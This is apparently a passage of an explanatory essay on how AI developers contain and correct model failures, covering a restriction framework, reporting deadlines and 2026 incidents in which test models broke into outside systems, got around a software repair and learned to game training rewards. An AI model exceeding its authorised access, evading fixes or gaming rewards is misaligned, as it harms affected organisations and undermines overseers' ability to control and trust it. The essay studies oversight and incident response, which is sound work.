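| Developer's first action | Cause removed 10 days later | Cause removed 30 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the agent off | 260 | 260 |
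| Adds a filter that stops 90% of deletions | 500 | 980 |
| Leaves the agent running | 2,660 | 7,460 |

A slow repair nearly doubles the number of lost files if the agent keeps running with the filter, but makes no difference if the agent is off. The filter also makes the problem look much smaller, so the developer may feel less pressure to finish the repair.

The calculation changes if a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose the agent instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of destroying a hospital's only copy of its records. Over the first 26 hours, before a filter is added, the chance of losing the records is about 0.26%. A filter that cuts the hourly risk by 90% still leaves a chance of about 0.72% over the next 30 days, almost three times the chance in the first 26 hours. No later repair would bring the records back.

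Some harm also continues after containment. O'Brien, Ee and Williams give the example of a user who gets a design for a dangerous pathogen from a model and circulates it widely. The developer can close the account and stop the model from producing more designs, but it can't recall the one already in circulation.

### The case for quick containment

Developers of hosted models can restrict or withdraw every copy remotely, which few manufacturers can do with their products. When a failure is dangerous, the time it takes to retrain a model therefore matters much less than the time it takes to turn it off. Similarly, power station operators can shut down a reactor before they know how to repair it. Developers can't withdraw open-weight models this way, but most of the leading American developers' best models are hosted.

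Gradual release should also limit the harm that happens before anyone notices a fault. OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", releasing increasingly capable systems step by step and learning from how people use them. A fault does less harm among a few thousand testers than among hundreds of millions of users. If the rate of harm is proportional to the number of users, starting with 1% of them cuts the harm before containment by 99%.

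OpenAI applied this idea to GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published two days before the launch, describes a plan to give a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities before offering them more widely to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop the model partway through a task if it appears to exceed its authority.

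Small trials and switching off a model both have limits. A small trial may miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that switching off a model gets harder as more organisations rely on it. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because they had been available for only hours or days.

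Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the reply assumes people can still switch the model off. Developers can do that today, and the incidents of 2026 don't show otherwise. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether this will remain true of much more capable models, and whether developers will recognise a dangerous tendency while they can still switch the model off.

### Preparing to restrict a model

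O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework for catastrophic risks that testing misses or that emerge after release. It groups the possible restrictions into five kinds:

- Restrictions on users, which block particular people or limit access to an approved list.
- Limits on frequency, such as the number of prompts, users or applications a model may serve.
- Restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering the model's answers or shortening the amount of text it can consider.
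- Restrictions on uses, including bans on high-stakes work and limits on the tools the model can operate.
- Shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these, for example by letting outside auditors keep full access while removing everyone else's ability to connect the model to other programs.

The process for using them has four stages. In preparation, the developer decides which evidence would trigger which restriction, who can order it and what customers will use instead. In monitoring and analysis, staff watch for those triggers and rule out false alarms. In execution, they contain the problem, tell the authorities and start to remove the cause. In recovery and follow-up, they test the repair, restore service and work out why earlier checks failed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an extremely high bar for bringing back a model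 that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe.

Much of this is meant to save time during execution. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented scenario in which an automatic limit suspends most customers' access when too many answers turn out to be unsatisfactory. The problem continues for the remaining customers, and the night team shuts the model down completely before the chief executive wakes up, because its instructions already give it the authority to do so. O'Brien and colleagues compare such shared authority to Toyota's production line, where any worker can stop production.

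For some failures, even a quick human decision is too slow. The trading firm Knight Capital, for example, lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. An automatic shutdown is faster, but frequent false alarms would interrupt service for customers and lead staff to ignore the warnings.

Companies also have reasons not to use these restrictions. Withdrawing a model can break customers' products, damage the developer's reputation and expose it to legal claims if its contracts don't allow for a withdrawal. Customers may also switch permanently to a less cautious competitor, in which case the withdrawal may not make the public much safer, especially if the competitor's model has the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies share information about dangerous faults and that governments consider penalties for failing to withdraw a dangerous model.

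These preparations were not standard in 2023. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) examined the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made that July and found significant room for further commitments or laws on monitoring models after release and responding to incidents.

### What developers noticed in 2026, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September, Australia's government learned that an OpenAI model had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

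| Incident | Start | Developer noticed | Affected organisation told | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July, and traced to OpenAI on 20 July | By 21 July | Mainly an internal research model, also GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April for the earliest | 23 to 24 July | From 27 July | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
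| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | A research model |

None of these incidents came from a product as customers use it. OpenAI and Anthropic had released some of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, but in the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents the models were being tested without the usual safeguards. A research model accessed the Medicare portal, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found the access while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity.

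Gradual release couldn't have limited the harm in these cases, because the harm happened outside the release process. A model can pose the most risk during testing, because the developer doesn't yet know what it can do and may remove its safeguards to find out.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a quick response to a problem that had gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by Friday. But the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The incidents were also hard to find by reading a sample, because they involved only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

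OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, about seven weeks before a security alert led the company to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A stopgap can hide the cause of a failure. In early July the models' activity disrupted an internal software service, and OpenAI's security team blocked a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't know about the wider pattern of behaviour. The engineers repaired the software competently, but the fault was also in the models, which got around the repair by 8 July, the day the rebuilt service was ready. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

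Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been. So Hugging Face had begun to contain the incident before OpenAI knew it was involved.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten this delay. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they must pause the activity. Such activity would therefore be contained about an hour after the first sign, whereas the alert on 19 July came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. If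 harm accumulated at a constant rate, this would prevent more than 99% of the damage. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks.

The hour begins only when the monitor detects something. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned about this incident, and the next failure may look different.

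The safeguards on OpenAI's public products give the reply better support. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, which are only containment measures, could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. But a rate 100 times lower produces just as many incidents if customers give the model 100 times as many comparable tasks.

OpenAI also reports progress on the models themselves. It says that in one test without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials in its announcement, and even no attempts in 100 trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. An improvement in one model also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in the next. Within weeks, OpenAI had shelved Astra's planned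 successor, GPT-6.1, partly because it exceeded its authority in tests.

### Can developers find faults while they are small?

Earlier in the year, Anthropic successfully corrected a fault in days rather than months, and nobody outside the company had to be exposed to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without doing the work properly. They returned to a copy saved before the habit appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the tasks that had taught the model the habit.

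By spring, however, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use longer than necessary.

To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, that model would take harmful actions to get a high score, including attacking other organisations' systems. Before this training, the model didn't misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment supports Anthropic's view that rewarding cheating can cause much more serious misbehaviour, though the company doesn't claim this was the only cause of the real incidents.

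Faults of this kind can therefore start small and visible, which is the premise of iterative deployment, but staff have to recognise what they are seeing. A model that games a reward in February may look like a nuisance, and in May OpenAI's team didn't connect what it saw with a possible attack. Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the problem too, and Anthropic expects monitoring to become harder to improve as models advance.

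### What it cost to stop

Both companies lost development time to slow correction because neither could just fix a line of code and continue. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then restored these uses one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The pause affected some of the training for Astra, which hadn't been involved in the incident.

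OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the attack to its own models. Even then, it kept some smaller experiments on hold. The company says the work came at great cost but doesn't give a figure.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. The cybersecurity tests had relied largely on one protection, the setup of the test environment, and Anthropic had to add more before it could safely resume. At the end of August, some of the riskiest training tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

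Slow correction makes containment more expensive, because the developer has to keep the model restricted for longer. This gives the company a reason to lift the restrictions too soon or accept a partial fix. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a company will sometimes accept a substantial cost, though OpenAI acted only after an embarrassing public incident.

Pausing was also easier for the companies than withdrawing a product would have been. Customers kept using ChatGPT and Claude throughout, and the companies mainly delayed future products. X and Waymo faced the harder choice of whether to restrict something people were already using, and both hesitated. No developer has yet had to decide whether the risk of a catastrophe justifies switching off a model that hospitals and energy companies depend on.

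Competition makes that decision even harder. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic now wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together, which would reduce that risk. Anthropic would benefit from this, having just had to slow down by itself, but the problem is real.

### How soon developers have to report an incident

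Affected organisations can start to protect themselves only once they know about a failure. Australia's government hadn't detected an OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal, and OpenAI waited almost four weeks after finding it to tell the agency responsible. During that time, the government had no reason to look for the weakness in the portal, even if others could have used it. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

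OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Neither containment nor a short warning requires a complete diagnosis, although there is some sense in checking the facts before alarming a foreign government.

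The law limits such delays for some incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026.

| Rules | Type of incident | Time to report |
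|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

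The EU deadlines are for a first report and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. California's deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or the danger. Both limit the time between discovery and reporting, but not the time before discovery, which may be months.

Probably neither set of rules covered the Medicare access. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the EU rules may not extend to a research model that entered an Australian website. Under a five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report by about 20 August, three weeks before it did. But that report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, since both sets of rules require developers to inform public authorities rather than the organisation affected.

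A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. OpenAI sent its email to the agency's public inbox, which staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, staff read the email on 11 September, and the agency told Australia's cybersecurity authorities on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details a week later. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers set up channels to the relevant authorities before an incident.
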